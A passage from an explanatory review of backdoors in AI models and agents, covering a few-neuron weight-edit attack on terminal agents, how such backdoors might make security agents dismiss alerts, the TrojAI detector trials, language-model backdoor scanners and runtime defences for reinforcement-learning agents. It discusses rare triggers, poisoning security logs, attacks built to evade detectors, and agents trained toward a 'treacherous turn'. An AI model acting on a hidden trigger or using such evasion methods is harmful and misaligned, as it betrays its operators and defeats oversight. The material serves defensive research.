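Editing seven neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model for terminal work, made it produce the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of triggered sessions. The attacker needed only 23 example sessions to prepare the edit. Editing six neurons in Qwen3.6-27B made it produce the command in 51.0% of triggered sessions when the attacker used 23 examples, and in 83.7% with about 2,400. Neither model produced the command in any of the sessions without the trigger.

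The edits barely changed the results of ordinary tests. On a mathematics competition from 2026, the original Qwen model solved 65.8% of problems per attempt, and the two edited versions solved 65.4% and 65.8%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the original solved 41 of 88 tasks (46.6%) and both edited versions solved 37 (42.0%). Each task was attempted only once, so chance could easily explain the difference. The edit is easier to detect in the model's weights, and detectors that examine them can often find it.

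The success rates come from recorded sessions. Zeng and colleagues checked whether the model's predictions at the right point contained the whole command, which in the main tests was a harmless message. They did not count how often agents executed it. When they required a file-deletion command in a particular harness's exact format, the edited Qwen model got it right 75% and 26% of the time in two harnesses the attacker had prepared for, and 40% of the time in one the attacker had not.

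The observation trigger was also unusually common. It was a string that already appeared in about half of the agent's recorded sessions, so a backdoor with this trigger would soon be noticed in daily use. A real attacker would want a rarer trigger, such as the name of one company's server.

Lazarus conflicts with an earlier sign that newer models were becoming harder to edit. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested published attacks under uniform conditions and found that weight edits which had worked on older models were much less effective on modern open ones. Apparently those methods had become outdated, and the newer models were not immune to weight edits. The same survey found that attack success depends strongly on the model and does not rise steadily with size, so Hu and colleagues' trend, measured only up to 4 billion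 parameters, may not extend to models hundreds of times larger.

### From coding agents to security agents

Most of these experiments used coding, terminal or web tasks, and none of the 2026 attacks targeted an agent that investigates alerts or defends a network. But backdoors can get into security agents in much the same ways. A security team that builds its agent on a downloaded model inherits whatever the publisher put into the weights, and later training on clean data may not remove it. As with other agents, a security agent's permissions limit the damage a backdoor can do, but those permissions may be unusually powerful because the agent needs them to contain an attack.

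The success rates transfer much less well to security agents, because these read different text, use other tools and often run in a harness built by their vendor. In Syros and colleagues' experiments, a new setting or a new harness could weaken a backdoor considerably. An intruder may also get few chances. A backdoor that works on 1.8% of tries, like the rare string in Hu and colleagues' largest model, would need about 39 independent tries for an even chance of success. Dozens of alerts from one intruder would probably attract attention before then.

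The most useful action for an attacker to trigger in a security agent may be closing an alert, which these studies did not test. Closing alerts is part of an alert triage agent's normal work, whereas fetching a script from an unknown server would be conspicuous, and other security tools might block it. Karlsen and Eilertsen's "Alice" experiment did aim at dismissal, but its published results can't distinguish a backdoor from a general failure to detect attacks.

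Researchers who run such a test will also have to measure success differently. Hu and colleagues counted any output that contained the attacker's command as a success. A security agent quotes malicious commands when it reports what an intruder did, so this measure would count honest reports as successful attacks. Syros and colleagues' stricter measure avoids this error by requiring the harness to execute the command with the intended effect.

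Intruders could try to poison a security agent's fine-tuning data through the logs they leave behind, since organisations may train on past investigations. They would control what the agent observes in those records, but not the replies it learns to give, which come from analysts or from another model. In *Kerkoporta* the attacker wrote both the observations and the replies. An intruder would first have to provoke the desired reply, for instance with a run of harmless alarms like the one imagined for Alice's account. A supplier or an employee who can edit the records could write the reply directly.

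## Searching a finished model for a backdoor

An organisation that downloads a finished model can usually search only its weights and behaviour for a backdoor. Some backdoors are provably undetectable by any efficient test, but attackers who poison data or edit a few neurons may leave traces that a tool can find. The most extensive trial of such tools was TrojAI, an IARPA programme that began in 2020. Reese and colleagues describe it in their final report.

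### How TrojAI tested detectors

The organisers built 19,264 models, from tiny malware classifiers to language models with 9 billion parameters, and put backdoors in about half of them. In each round they published some of the models, labelled as clean or backdoored, and kept the rest on government servers. Each team submitted its detector as a sealed software package, which ran on those servers without internet access or human help and estimated the probability that each hidden model contained a backdoor.

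The organisers eventually chose AUC as the main score. This is the chance that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher probability of being backdoored than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. When the organisers prepared a round on Android malware classifiers, their strongest baseline detector reached 0.87, but only 0.62 on the hardest type of trigger.

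AUC depends only on how a detector ranks models, so a detector can score well and still give most clean models a probability above 50% of having a backdoor. The original main score, cross-entropy, depends on the probabilities and heavily penalises confident wrong answers. Lower cross-entropy is better, and a detector that always answered 50% would score 0.69. The organisers switched to AUC after teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to improve their cross-entropy.

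### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights and never runs the model. One team's detector worked in three steps:

1. For each layer of every published model, it calculated summary figures such as the largest weight, the average and the spread. It could add singular values, which measure how strongly the layer amplifies different patterns in its input.
2. It trained a standard classifier, such as a random forest, to tell clean models from backdoored ones by these figures.
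3. It calculated the same figures for each hidden model and applied the classifier to them.

The method is fast, and in the Android round it took 12 minutes to process all the models.

Another team's detector looks for backdoors in the last layer of a classifier, which has one row of weights for each class. If a backdoor sends every triggered input to one class, an unusually wide range of internal patterns must lead to that class, so large positive weights tend to build up in its row. The detector adds up the weights in each row and looks for an outlier among the sums. This can't work on a malware classifier with only two classes, because neither of two sums can be an outlier.

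Weight analysis is also complicated by the arbitrary order of neurons. If two neurons in a layer swap places along with their connections, the network computes the same function, but a comparison of individual weights shows large differences. To address this, one team sorted the weights in each layer by size. On networks trained from different random starting points, sorting raised AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for models that read handwritten digits, and from 0.44 to 0.90 for models that recognise traffic signs. Sorting made detection worse when all the models came from the same pretrained network and so already had their neurons in the same order. For one type of network, AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.80.

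Reese and colleagues found that the method was less accurate on larger models when the dataset and trigger type were held fixed, although differences in network design may explain part of the trend. A backdoor in a large network can be spread over many small changes, each within the normal variation of the network's weights. This is especially easy if the network has far more capacity than its task requires. Larger models also produce more summary figures, so the classifier needs more examples to learn which figures matter. The organisers could supply over 1,000 example models in some image rounds, but no more than 12 in any round on large language models.

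### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion runs the model and tries to reconstruct the trigger. For an image classifier, the detector takes clean images of one class and picks another class as the possible target. It adds a patch to the images and calculates how a small change to each pixel in the patch would affect the target's score. It adjusts the patch repeatedly, keeping it as small as possible, until the model assigns most of the images to the target class or the search fails. After repeating this for the other classes, it examines any class that needed an unusually small patch.

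The search is slow because there are so many combinations to try. K-Arm, a scanning tool, concentrates on the classes where the patch is shrinking fastest, which cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with earlier tools. Models that locate several objects in an image were harder to scan. Existing scanners needed about 50 hours for each model, and the time limit was 10 minutes. ODSCAN cut the scanning time to a few hundred seconds and reached an AUC of 0.93 in a round where the weight statistics scored 0.75.

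Text is harder to search than images because a word can't change gradually. Piccolo, the tool that Kaneko later tested on poisoned language models, replaces the unknown trigger word with a probability for every word in the vocabulary and adjusts those probabilities. It seldom recovers the whole trigger, so it checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the likely words. Across 3,839 models, it reached an AUC of about 0.9.

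A tool called BAIT searches large language models for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. If poisoning has taught a model to produce a fixed sentence, the first word of that sentence makes the next ones very likely, whatever the prompt. BAIT tries each vocabulary item as the first word, follows the most probable continuations, and flags the model if one of them stays highly probable throughout.

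BAIT scored a perfect 1.00 in the first language-model round, but that round had only 12 hidden models and its backdoors were easy to find. For example, one model completed its own trigger by adding "laboratory thermometer" when given the word "mercury". An alert triage model would be harder for BAIT to judge because the attacker's output may be the single word "benign", which a clean model also produces many times a day.

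Attackers can also design backdoors to resist inversion. Researchers in the programme built one such attack, GRASP, which changes how sharply the model reacts to inputs close to the trigger. It evaded detectors that search for a trigger by gradually adjusting a candidate. Inversion is also less reliable when triggers are large or diffuse, or when several triggers share one target.

### Scores on security models

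The security rounds used models that resemble commercial detectors, and the organisers mostly poisoned them with the clean-label method of Severi and colleagues.

In the PDF round, small neural networks classified documents using 135 statistics, such as the number of pages. The trigger used 3 to 30 of these, and the organisers kept only combinations that could occur in a valid PDF file. In the Android round, the trigger could only change the permissions and hardware that an app requests, which any developer can edit. The botnet models were image-recognition networks that classified network sessions from their first 784 bytes, arranged as a small greyscale image. Their triggers changed only the content of the packets, so the headers remained valid.

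The table gives AUC for these rounds and for two rounds on reinforcement-learning agents.

| Models | Weight statistics | Best method that runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| PDF malware | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Android malware | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Botnet traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Lava agents, abnormal trigger | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Lava agents, ordinary trigger | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The teams therefore did far better on Android models than the organisers' baseline. The botnet scores are much weaker, and they are imprecise because there were only 48 hidden models. If half of those had backdoors, an AUC of 0.72 is uncertain by about plus or minus 0.15. The probabilities from the weight statistics had a cross-entropy of 0.97, so a detector that always answered 50% would have scored better.

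The PDF and Android models were small and the botnet models much larger, which fits the idea that backdoors are harder to find in larger models. However, the organisers first supplied only 48 example models for the botnet round, compared with 120 for each of the others, so a lack of training examples could also explain the result. They later released a second version with 384 examples and randomised network addresses, which stopped the models from relying on particular addresses.

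In the packer round, copies of MalConv identified the packer used on a piece of malware. A packer is a tool that compresses or disguises programs. The trigger was an extra section of arbitrary bytes, which made the model more likely to name a packer called UPX. This mistake could misdirect an analyst, but it wouldn't by itself let malware through. Reese and colleagues report no score for this round or for the second botnet version in their main results tables.

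The teams' high scores depended on having 120 Android classifiers, labelled as clean or backdoored, that the organisers had built in the same way as the ones being tested. Few buyers have such a collection. A company that buys one classifier would have to train the collection itself and guess how an attacker might have poisoned the model.

### Agents that walk into lava

In the reinforcement-learning rounds, an agent had to cross a grid to a green square without stepping in lava. The backdoor made it head for the lava. At first, the trigger changed all the numbers in the agent's observation and could push them outside their normal range. A later round used an in-distribution trigger, five lava squares forming a cross, which could also appear by chance in the random layouts.

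The best detector placed the agent in ordinary states, without searching for the trigger, and measured how each part of the observation affected the agent's choice of move and its estimate of future reward. Nearby lava made clean agents less inclined to move towards it, but the backdoored agents lacked this aversion even when no trigger was present. A detector developed for the abnormal trigger scored 0.98 on the cross-shaped one without adjustment.

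A similar check on a network defence agent would test whether signs of an intruder on the operational server reduce the agent's estimate of future reward. This check might miss a backdoor like the one Rathbun and colleagues planted. The lava backdoor rewarded agents for reaching the lava they should avoid, which may have changed the reward they expected from lava in general. An agent that has only learned to sleep when it sees a trigger could still estimate the effect of intrusions correctly the rest of the time.

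In another environment, a wheeled robot drove towards a target while other objects wandered around it. The trigger was a pattern in the objects' movements, such as following the robot or flanking it. This resembles a network attack more closely, since the attacker activates the backdoor by moving, without tampering with the agent's sensors. The main results tables don't cover this environment either.

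The organisers also tried to make agents conceal misbehaviour without poisoning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for a system that behaves well while people can still stop it and turns on them once they can't. The organisers built simple environments with an observer and rewarded agents for such a turn, but no agent developed it through ordinary training. They could easily create similar behaviour by poisoning the training or training the agent to imitate examples. The failure is weak evidence about more capable systems, because the agents and environments were very simple.

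### False alarms from natural trojans

Trigger inversion can find a patch that acts as a trigger even on a clean model. Such natural trojans, along with ordinary errors, caused many false positives throughout the programme. In object detection, some patches changed a clean model's output on more than half of the images. ODSCAN's reconstructions of planted triggers often worked on only 50% to 70% of images, so the success rate alone couldn't distinguish planted triggers from natural ones.

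A tool called Ex-Ray distinguishes planted patches from natural ones by examining the model's internal features. Suppose two people differ only in their noses, and a patch makes the model mistake one for the other. Ex-Ray classifies the patch as natural if it acts on the same features as swapping the noses would, and as planted if it acts on unrelated features. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of three existing scanners by 2% to 41%.

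The organisers tried to limit the problem by training accurate models that resisted small adversarial changes. Many commercial classifiers probably lack this protection, so scanners may raise more false alarms on them than in TrojAI. For a malware classifier, such an alarm is still worth investigating, because an attacker could exploit the weakness that caused it.

### Detectors that did not transfer

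Reese and colleagues took detectors from three image classification rounds and ran each on the models from the other two. Many that did well in their own round did poorly elsewhere, although one team's later entries worked on a wider range of models. If detectors do poorly even on other sets of image classifiers, a good score on images is weak evidence that a tool will work on alerts or network traffic. The teams also had to do substantial work to adapt their methods to each new field.

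Combining detectors from several teams gave better predictions. In one image round, a random forest that combined them had a cross-entropy of 0.148, compared with 0.233 when it used only the best single team's detectors. In a text round, the figures were 0.203 and 0.280. The combination still needed example models to learn how much to rely on each detector.

### Removing a backdoor once found

In its last year TrojAI also held rounds on repairing models. Teams received a model that might be clean or backdoored and had to return a safe version. The organisers scored each repair by its fidelity:

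fidelity = share of attack success removed × share of ordinary performance kept

They set the first factor to 1 for clean models, which have no attack to remove. In a leaderboard snapshot from the final language-model round, the best of seven entries had an average fidelity of 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66% of the time after its repairs.

A score of 0.52 is only 0.09 more than a tool that changed nothing would get. The published averages imply that 12 of the 21 models had backdoors and nine were clean. Such a tool would score 1 on each clean model and 0 on the others, for an average of 9/21, or 0.43. Three of the seven entries scored below that. One of them reduced attack success to 41%, but its models then got only 25% on a four-option knowledge test, the same as guessing.

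Image classifiers were easier to repair. One team added a network that corrected the classifier's internal activity as it processed each image. Triggers then worked 7% of the time, and the backdoored models kept 96% accuracy on clean images. However, the team had trained this network on a collection that included 144 similar backdoored classifiers, and the backdoor remained in the weights. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved and that a repaired model may retain part of its backdoor.

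### Reconstructing triggers in language models

Companies already scan downloaded model files for malicious code, but these scans don't reveal a poisoned model. Microsoft explains that such a model contains a learned rule linking a trigger to an action, but no malicious program.

In February 2026 Microsoft released research on a scanner for open-weight language models, whose weights anyone can download. Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor, and the scanner exploits this. According to AI-Radar's *Microsoft svela metodo per stanare backdoor dormienti in modelli AI*, the scanner gives the model the markers that normally open a turn in a chat. The model often responds with fragments of the poisoned examples, including the trigger, and the scanner examines these fragments as possible triggers.

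AI News reports that the scanner detected 36 (88%) of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. The scanner also reconstructed working triggers for most of the models trained to write vulnerable code. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner may also miss backdoors that an attacker creates by editing weights directly, because the model then has no poisoned training examples to repeat.

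Independent tests are less encouraging. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, presented at ICML 2026, compared a range of detection methods on several kinds of attack. Some methods could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed what the backdoor was. Without knowing that, an owner can't easily tell a correct flag from a false one, or search old logs for uses of the trigger.

A trigger also does not have to be a particular word or phrase. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes a backdoor triggered by requests written in heavy Gen Z slang, which leaves no fixed text for a scanner to reconstruct. It also describes backdoors trained to produce the same internal activity as a clean model when the trigger appears, which is meant to defeat detectors that look for unusual activity.

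### Steering a model towards its backdoor

Another approach tries to activate the backdoor from inside the model. A steering vector is a set of numbers that a researcher adds to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* used steering vectors found without labelled examples to detect backdoors affecting a simple arithmetic task in a version of Qwen with 1.8 billion parameters.

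Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify the trigger itself. They assumed that the defender knows what the backdoor does but not what activates it, and considered only triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They searched for steering vectors that produced the known action without the trigger. To interpret a vector, they compared it with features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into simpler parts. The method recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

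The owner of an alert triage model could make the same assumption, since the most likely target action is dismissal. But the model also dismisses alerts for many legitimate reasons, so a vector that causes dismissal might represent ordinary signs of harmless activity rather than a backdoor.

### Comparing a model with its original

Many downloaded models are modified versions of a well-known one. If the owner can get the original from a trusted source, subtracting its weights from the downloaded model's shows exactly what changed. Zeng and colleagues recommend this check for detecting edits like those made by their Lazarus attack, which changes a few groups of weights a great deal, whereas legitimate fine-tuning changes many weights slightly.

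*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) shows that comparing a model's weights with the original's can reveal much more than ordinary tests. Tanveer planted a backdoor in Phi-2, a model with 2.78 billion parameters, in under six minutes. The edit changed about 5,600 parameters, or 0.0002% of the total. On eight ordinary prompts, the edited model's most likely next word matched the original's at every position checked, but comparing the weights revealed a large outlier. A separate check of the weights' statistical structure flagged only one of the two weight tables that had changed.

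TrojAI provides further evidence that having an original model to compare against helps in finding backdoors. For question-answering models, subtracting a reference model's weights raised one method's AUC from 0.90 to 0.97. But for the lava agents with the cross-shaped trigger, the AUC was 0.89 with or without the subtraction.

Comparing a model with its published original reveals only changes made after publication. If an attacker poisoned the original's training data, both versions contain the backdoor, and subtracting one from the other cancels it out. Poisoned fine-tuning data is also hard to detect by comparison, because the harmful changes are mixed with legitimate ones throughout the model. A matching checksum, a short code calculated from a file, confirms that the file is the one the publisher released, but not that it is safe.

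### Judging a model without its original

Sometimes no trustworthy original exists. *Watch the Weights* (2025) argues that substitute data can't solve this problem, because even a large and varied collection may contain nothing that activates an unknown backdoor. It recommends analysing the weights directly instead.

Zeng and colleagues used AI agents to build a detector for their own attack. The detector doesn't need a clean copy of the model for comparison. It flagged 91.4% of edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the others. This suggests that weight analysis can still work on large models when the backdoor sits in a handful of neurons. But these figures apply to the kind of edit the detector was built to find. They don't show how well it would detect a backdoor learned from poisoned data, or an edit that the attacker had already tested against the detector.

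Tanveer's scanner, Neural Sentinel, can also work without an original. It searches for words that might be triggers, measures the model's internal response to them and inspects the output for signs of an attack. He tested it on five backdoored models and 17 clean ones. It labelled four of the backdoored models "backdoored". It labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models.

The stronger label was therefore never wrong in this test, but the weaker one was useless because every clean model received it. A buyer could use the scanner to justify rejecting a model, but not to approve one. Tanveer developed the scanner on the same 22 models, so it may do worse on new ones. Even without that problem, 17 clean models are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of about 16% for the stronger label.

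### What a flag is worth

About half of the models in TrojAI had backdoors, but the proportion on a public repository is probably much lower. This affects how much an owner should trust a flag. Suppose that one checkpoint in 1,000 contains an edit of the Lazarus type, and someone runs Zeng and colleagues' detector on a million checkpoints:

| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Edited | 1,000 | 914 |
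| Clean | 999,000 | 96,903 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 97,817 |

Only 914 of the 97,817 flags are correct, or about one in 107. The detector misses few edited models, but clean models are so common that a 9.7% false-positive rate produces far more false alarms than correct flags. For half of the flags to be correct, that rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, roughly a hundredth of its current value.

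A flag is more likely to be correct when the owner already has reason to be suspicious. If one checkpoint in ten from a particular source contains an edit, about 51% of the flags are correct. A flag on a model from an unknown account therefore deserves more weight than the same flag on an official release.

An unflagged model is safer than average, but it may still have a backdoor. In the example, 86 of the 902,183 checkpoints that the detector doesn't flag are edited, so the risk falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,500. These figures cover only Lazarus edits, and a model that passes could still contain a backdoor from poisoned training data.

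A repository can't reject nearly a tenth of its models on this evidence, but it can use the detector to choose which ones to examine more closely. Comparing a flagged model with its original is a sensible next step, because it uses information the detector didn't have. Running a second detector that looks for the same pattern in the weights would help less, since it might make the same mistakes. Even if it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, only about one in 12 of the models flagged by both would contain an edit.

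## Catching a triggered action while the agent runs

A scan before deployment can miss a backdoor, so an owner may also want a safeguard that runs alongside the agent and intervenes when a trigger appears. Researchers have proposed four kinds for agents trained by reinforcement learning: cleaning what the agent observes, monitoring its neurons, monitoring how it chooses actions, and simulating where its next move would lead. All four have to work between two moves, and they all sometimes interfere with an agent that is doing its job properly.

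### Earlier defences that retrain the agent

Earlier defences reconstructed the trigger and then trained the agent to ignore it. In *PolicyCleanse* (2023), Guo, Li and colleagues do this for two-player games in which the trigger is a series of moves by the opponent. They train a second agent to play against the suspect agent, and reward the second agent when the suspect does badly. It moves for 10 to 40 steps and then stands still for 50, because a triggered agent takes a while to fail visibly. If the suspect agent falls over or its reward drops far below normal, they treat the moves as a likely trigger. They then replace the suspect agent's bad responses with better ones and retrain it on the corrected games.

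The method correctly classified all 50 backdoored agents and all 50 clean ones tested in each game. However, a single search often failed. In the hardest setting, searches found a trigger from only about 12% of random starting positions, so the owner has to repeat the search many times.

As Vyas explains, BIRD, which Xuan Chen and colleagues published in 2023, looks for a trigger by searching for a small change to the agent's observation that makes the agent predict an unusually high reward, because poisoned training usually links the trigger to high rewards. If the same change lowers the reward the agent actually receives, BIRD classifies the agent as backdoored. It then resets the neurons that respond most strongly to the change and retrains the agent.

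SHINE, by Zhuowen Yuan and colleagues (2024), uses recorded games that may contain the real trigger. It finds the steps that led to failure and the parts of the observation that mattered most at those steps. It then retrains the agent to cope with those parts while limiting any loss of ordinary performance. SHINE can therefore help only if someone has already used the trigger in the recorded games.

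### Cleaning the observation

Bharti and colleagues proposed a defence in 2022 that filters the agent's input and leaves the agent unchanged. The owner first runs the agent where no trigger can appear and records its observations. A standard calculation on the covariance matrix, which describes how the parts of the observation vary together, finds the directions in which these clean observations vary most, and these directions form the "safe subspace". The filter then projects each new observation onto this subspace before the agent receives it, which removes everything outside the subspace.

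Suppose an observation consists of three numbers and the third is always zero in clean runs. The safe subspace then contains every combination of the first two, with the third fixed at zero. If an attacker adds a trigger that changes (4, 7, 0) to (4, 7, 5), the projection changes it back to (4, 7, 0) and the trigger doesn't reach the agent.

Bharti and colleagues prove that the filtered agent performs close to optimally even when the trigger is present. According to Vyas, the proof needs three assumptions:

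- Clean observations barely vary outside the safe subspace.
- The agent's policy is smooth, so a small change in its input causes only a small change in its behaviour.
- The trigger lies entirely outside the safe subspace and is limited in size.

An in-distribution trigger breaks the third assumption. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) tested this in Breakout, where the player knocks tiles out of a wall. With about 21,000 clean observations, the filter removed a white square in the corner of the screen and fully restored the agent's score. But it didn't remove a trigger that looked like a missing tile, however many observations they collected. The algorithm also ran for several days, longer than it had taken to train the agent.

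Rathbun and colleagues tested the filter against their own attack in the game Q\*bert. The filter cut the attack's success rate to 18% while the agent kept a high return, but it failed against an attacker who had prepared for it.

The filter should remove the trigger that Rathbun and colleagues used on the factory network, because their true-or-false indicator never changes in clean games. It would not remove a trigger made from a combination of alerts that office users also set off by accident. The filter could do harm if the owner collected the clean observations on a network that was not under attack. The bits that report an intrusion on the operational server would never have changed in that data, so the filter would erase them during a real intrusion. The clean data must therefore include attacks, but without the trigger.

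### Watching the agent's neurons

A trigger that looks ordinary may still cause unusual activity inside the agent. Vyas and colleagues built a detector based on this idea, called Neural Watchdog in Vyas's thesis. They tested it on a grid-world task like TrojAI's lava crossing, with a similar cross-shaped trigger that sends the agent into the lava. The lava wall, its gap and three extra lava squares change position in every episode, and the cross appears when the extra squares line up with the wall.

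Vyas and colleagues trained one clean agent and one backdoored agent, and both succeeded in about 95% of episodes without the trigger. The attacker's training had rewarded the backdoored agent for reaching the trigger much as it did for reaching the goal, so the trigger and the goal might have produced similar activity in its network. The researchers recorded the activity of 256 neurons in 1,000 episodes with the goal in view and 1,000 with the trigger in view. Many neurons behaved differently in the two cases, and a statistical test showed that the differences were unlikely to be due to chance.

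The detector itself learns only from clean episodes, because an owner doesn't know the trigger. It works in three steps:

1. Record the activity of 64 neurons over 10,000 clean episodes.
2. Set a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. Vyas and colleagues tried three lower limits (the 0.5th, 1st and 2nd percentiles) and three upper ones (the 98th, 99th and 99.5th), which gave nine simple classifiers.
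3. Count how many activations fall outside their limits, and raise an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold.

The count needs a threshold because some neurons fall outside their limits even in clean episodes. With limits at the 2nd and 98th percentiles, each neuron is outside them 4% of the time in those episodes, so two or three of the 64 are typically outside at any moment.

This pair of limits gave the best result, detecting 92% of the episodes with a trigger and wrongly flagging 3% of the clean ones. Most of the nine classifiers had an AUC above 0.95, and the highest was 0.98. The calculation adds almost no delay. Unlike the TrojAI detectors, the method doesn't need a collection of other agents labelled as clean or backdoored, but the owner must be able to read the agent's internal activity.

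These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Vyas and colleagues tried 80 thresholds on each classifier and reported the best combination. An owner without examples of the trigger could only choose a threshold based on the false alarms it produced. Vyas and colleagues also tested only one backdoored agent in one type of environment.

The published rates also apply to whole episodes, so they don't show how many alarms came before the agent reached the lava. The recordings contain about three observations per episode with the trigger, which suggests that the agent reaches the lava within a few moves. The detector can't correct the agent, so Vyas and colleagues suggest that an alarm should start a fallback, such as handing control to a person.

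### Watching the choice of actions

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, monitor only the probabilities that the agent gives to its possible actions. They first record the average μ and the standard deviation σ of each action's probability p in clean runs. While the agent is in use, they calculate a drift score at every step:

drift = ½ × sum over all actions of ((p − μ) / σ)²

Suppose a defence agent normally gives Sleep a probability of 10%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A rise to 15% adds 0.5 to the score, while a rise to 90% adds 128.

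BehaviorGuard judges a whole run by combining the average drift with the share of steps that had unusual scores. It raises an alarm if the result is higher than in 95% of clean runs. It uses a separate limit, which 5% of clean steps exceed, to decide when to correct individual actions. Once five steps in a row exceed this limit, it starts replacing the agent's actions, each with a probability of 50%. The replacement is the most common action at the same point in clean games.

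With the trigger present, BehaviorGuard raised the average score in Breakout from 33 to 518, and its detection AUC was above 0.90 in all four Atari games. Against an attack that keeps its rewards within the normal range, as Q-Incept does, BehaviorGuard scored 1.09 on a scale where 1 means full recovery, compared with 0.72 for SHINE and 0.64 for BIRD. Yu and colleagues say BIRD and SHINE did worse because they look for abnormal rewards.

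The score of 518 is higher than the 445 the agent earned with no trigger and no defence. This is surprising because the method overrides the agent with prerecorded moves chosen by time step, regardless of what is happening in the game. One possible explanation is that an Atari game unfolds in much the same way each time, so a move that was good at step 200 in earlier games is often good again. This wouldn't be true on a network, where the right machine to restore depends on where the intruder is.

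The source of the clean runs also matters. If they come from the suspect agent with no trigger present, the baseline already includes any permanent shift the backdoor causes, so BehaviorGuard can detect only the moment of activation. If they come from a different agent known to be clean, the owner could use that agent instead.

Drift is harder to interpret in competitive games, because a clean agent's behaviour varies widely with what its opponents do. The backdoored agents varied less than the clean ones. Yu and colleagues therefore added a measure of how quickly the pattern of drift changes. At a fixed false-positive rate of 1%, the method then caught 88–92% of triggered games, up from 45–52%. They haven't yet tested it against an attacker who trains the agent to keep its drift low.

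The five-step delay would be a serious weakness on the factory network, where one badly timed Sleep can give red root access. Red could reach the operational server before BehaviorGuard began replacing actions. A shorter delay would reduce this risk but cause more false corrections.

### Planning ahead

Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, use a simulator twice, to search for triggers before deployment and to choose safer actions afterwards. The search adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs use to look several moves ahead. It plays the attacker's side:

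1. From a given state, it tries a move for the attacker, either at random or close to the most damaging move found so far.
2. It simulates the agent's response and measures how much reward the agent loses.
3. It credits that loss to the whole sequence of moves, so that later tries concentrate on the most damaging sequences.
4. It replays the best sequences to confirm that they reliably make the agent fail.

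The search needs no access to the agent's weights. Chen and colleagues tried it on simulated robots and a simulated radio network where an agent assigns phones to base stations and one malicious phone sends the trigger. They ran each method from 500 random starting points, with up to 1,000 episodes for each. The table shows the share of these searches that found at least one trigger.

| Setting | Random moves | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
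|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-like robots | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoid robots | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Radio network, trigger almost always works | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Radio network, trigger sometimes works | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Radio network, trigger rarely works | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

Plan2Cleanse found no triggers in clean agents. It had the greatest advantage when the backdoor rarely responded, which is also when ordinary testing is most likely to miss it. The search can still miss a rare trigger, and the safeguard then offers no protection against it.

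Once the agent is in use, Plan2Cleanse compares each of the opponent's moves with the triggers it has found. If a move is close to a known trigger, Plan2Cleanse simulates several alternatives to the agent's next action and chooses the one that leads to the highest reward. Otherwise, the agent acts as usual. Each correction takes about 2,000 simulated steps in the robot games and 50 in the radio network, where it took 26 milliseconds on a desktop computer. That is fast enough for that kind of controller.

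The corrections restored the radio network's average data rate to above 11.5 gigabytes per second, compared with 12.1 for a clean agent. With the trigger present, they raised the humanoid robot's win rate from 34.7% to 53.3%, while retraining with PolicyCleanse raised it only to 39.7%. A clean humanoid won 47.0% of games without any planning, so some of the improvement probably came from the planning. PolicyCleanse did better in the ant game, with a win rate of 40.3% compared with 31.3% for the corrections.

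The search would suit the factory network as a test before deployment, because the network's simulator is public and red has a limited set of moves. An owner could look for sequences of red's moves that make blue sleep. The search would find a trigger like Rathbun and colleagues' indicator only if it could also change inputs that red can't control.

Using the corrections during an attack would be much harder. Plan2Cleanse has to see the opponent's moves and start its simulations from the current state, but blue can't see red's moves or the full state of the network. Blue would have to guess both from incomplete alerts, and a wrong guess could make a bad action look safe.

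### What other researchers found

Many of the available comparisons come from teams that also present their own defence. Yu and colleagues ran the most extensive one. The table gives average scores in two Atari games, without and with the trigger, and the time each method needed.

| Defence | Breakout, without / with | Space Invaders, without / with | Preparation | Running 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
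| None | 445 / 33 | 722 / 114 | none | 14 min |
| Observation cleaning | 212 / 221 | 282 / 429 | 56 min | 77 min |
| BIRD | 478 / 404 | 626 / 653 | 80 min | 14 min |
| SHINE | 506 / 571 | 880 / 952 | 405 min | 14 min |
| BehaviorGuard | 465 / 518 | 775 / 783 | 19 min | 16 min |

Cleaning the observation partly protected the agent, but it more than halved scores in ordinary games and made the agent take over five times as long to run. SHINE gave the highest scores but took nearly seven hours to prepare. BehaviorGuard gave scores close to SHINE's with far less preparation and slowed the agent by about 18%.

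Chen and colleagues reached different conclusions about two of these methods. They used SHINE's official code and exchanged emails with its first author, but couldn't reproduce its published results. Cleaning caused little harm in their tests. The agent scored 21.5 in Breakout with cleaning, compared with 22.9 without the trigger or any defence. They stopped each game after 550 steps, which may have left less time for errors to build up.

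Their figures for cleaning and BIRD also need checking. In two games, both methods have identical reported averages and standard deviations with and without the trigger. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to agree so exactly.

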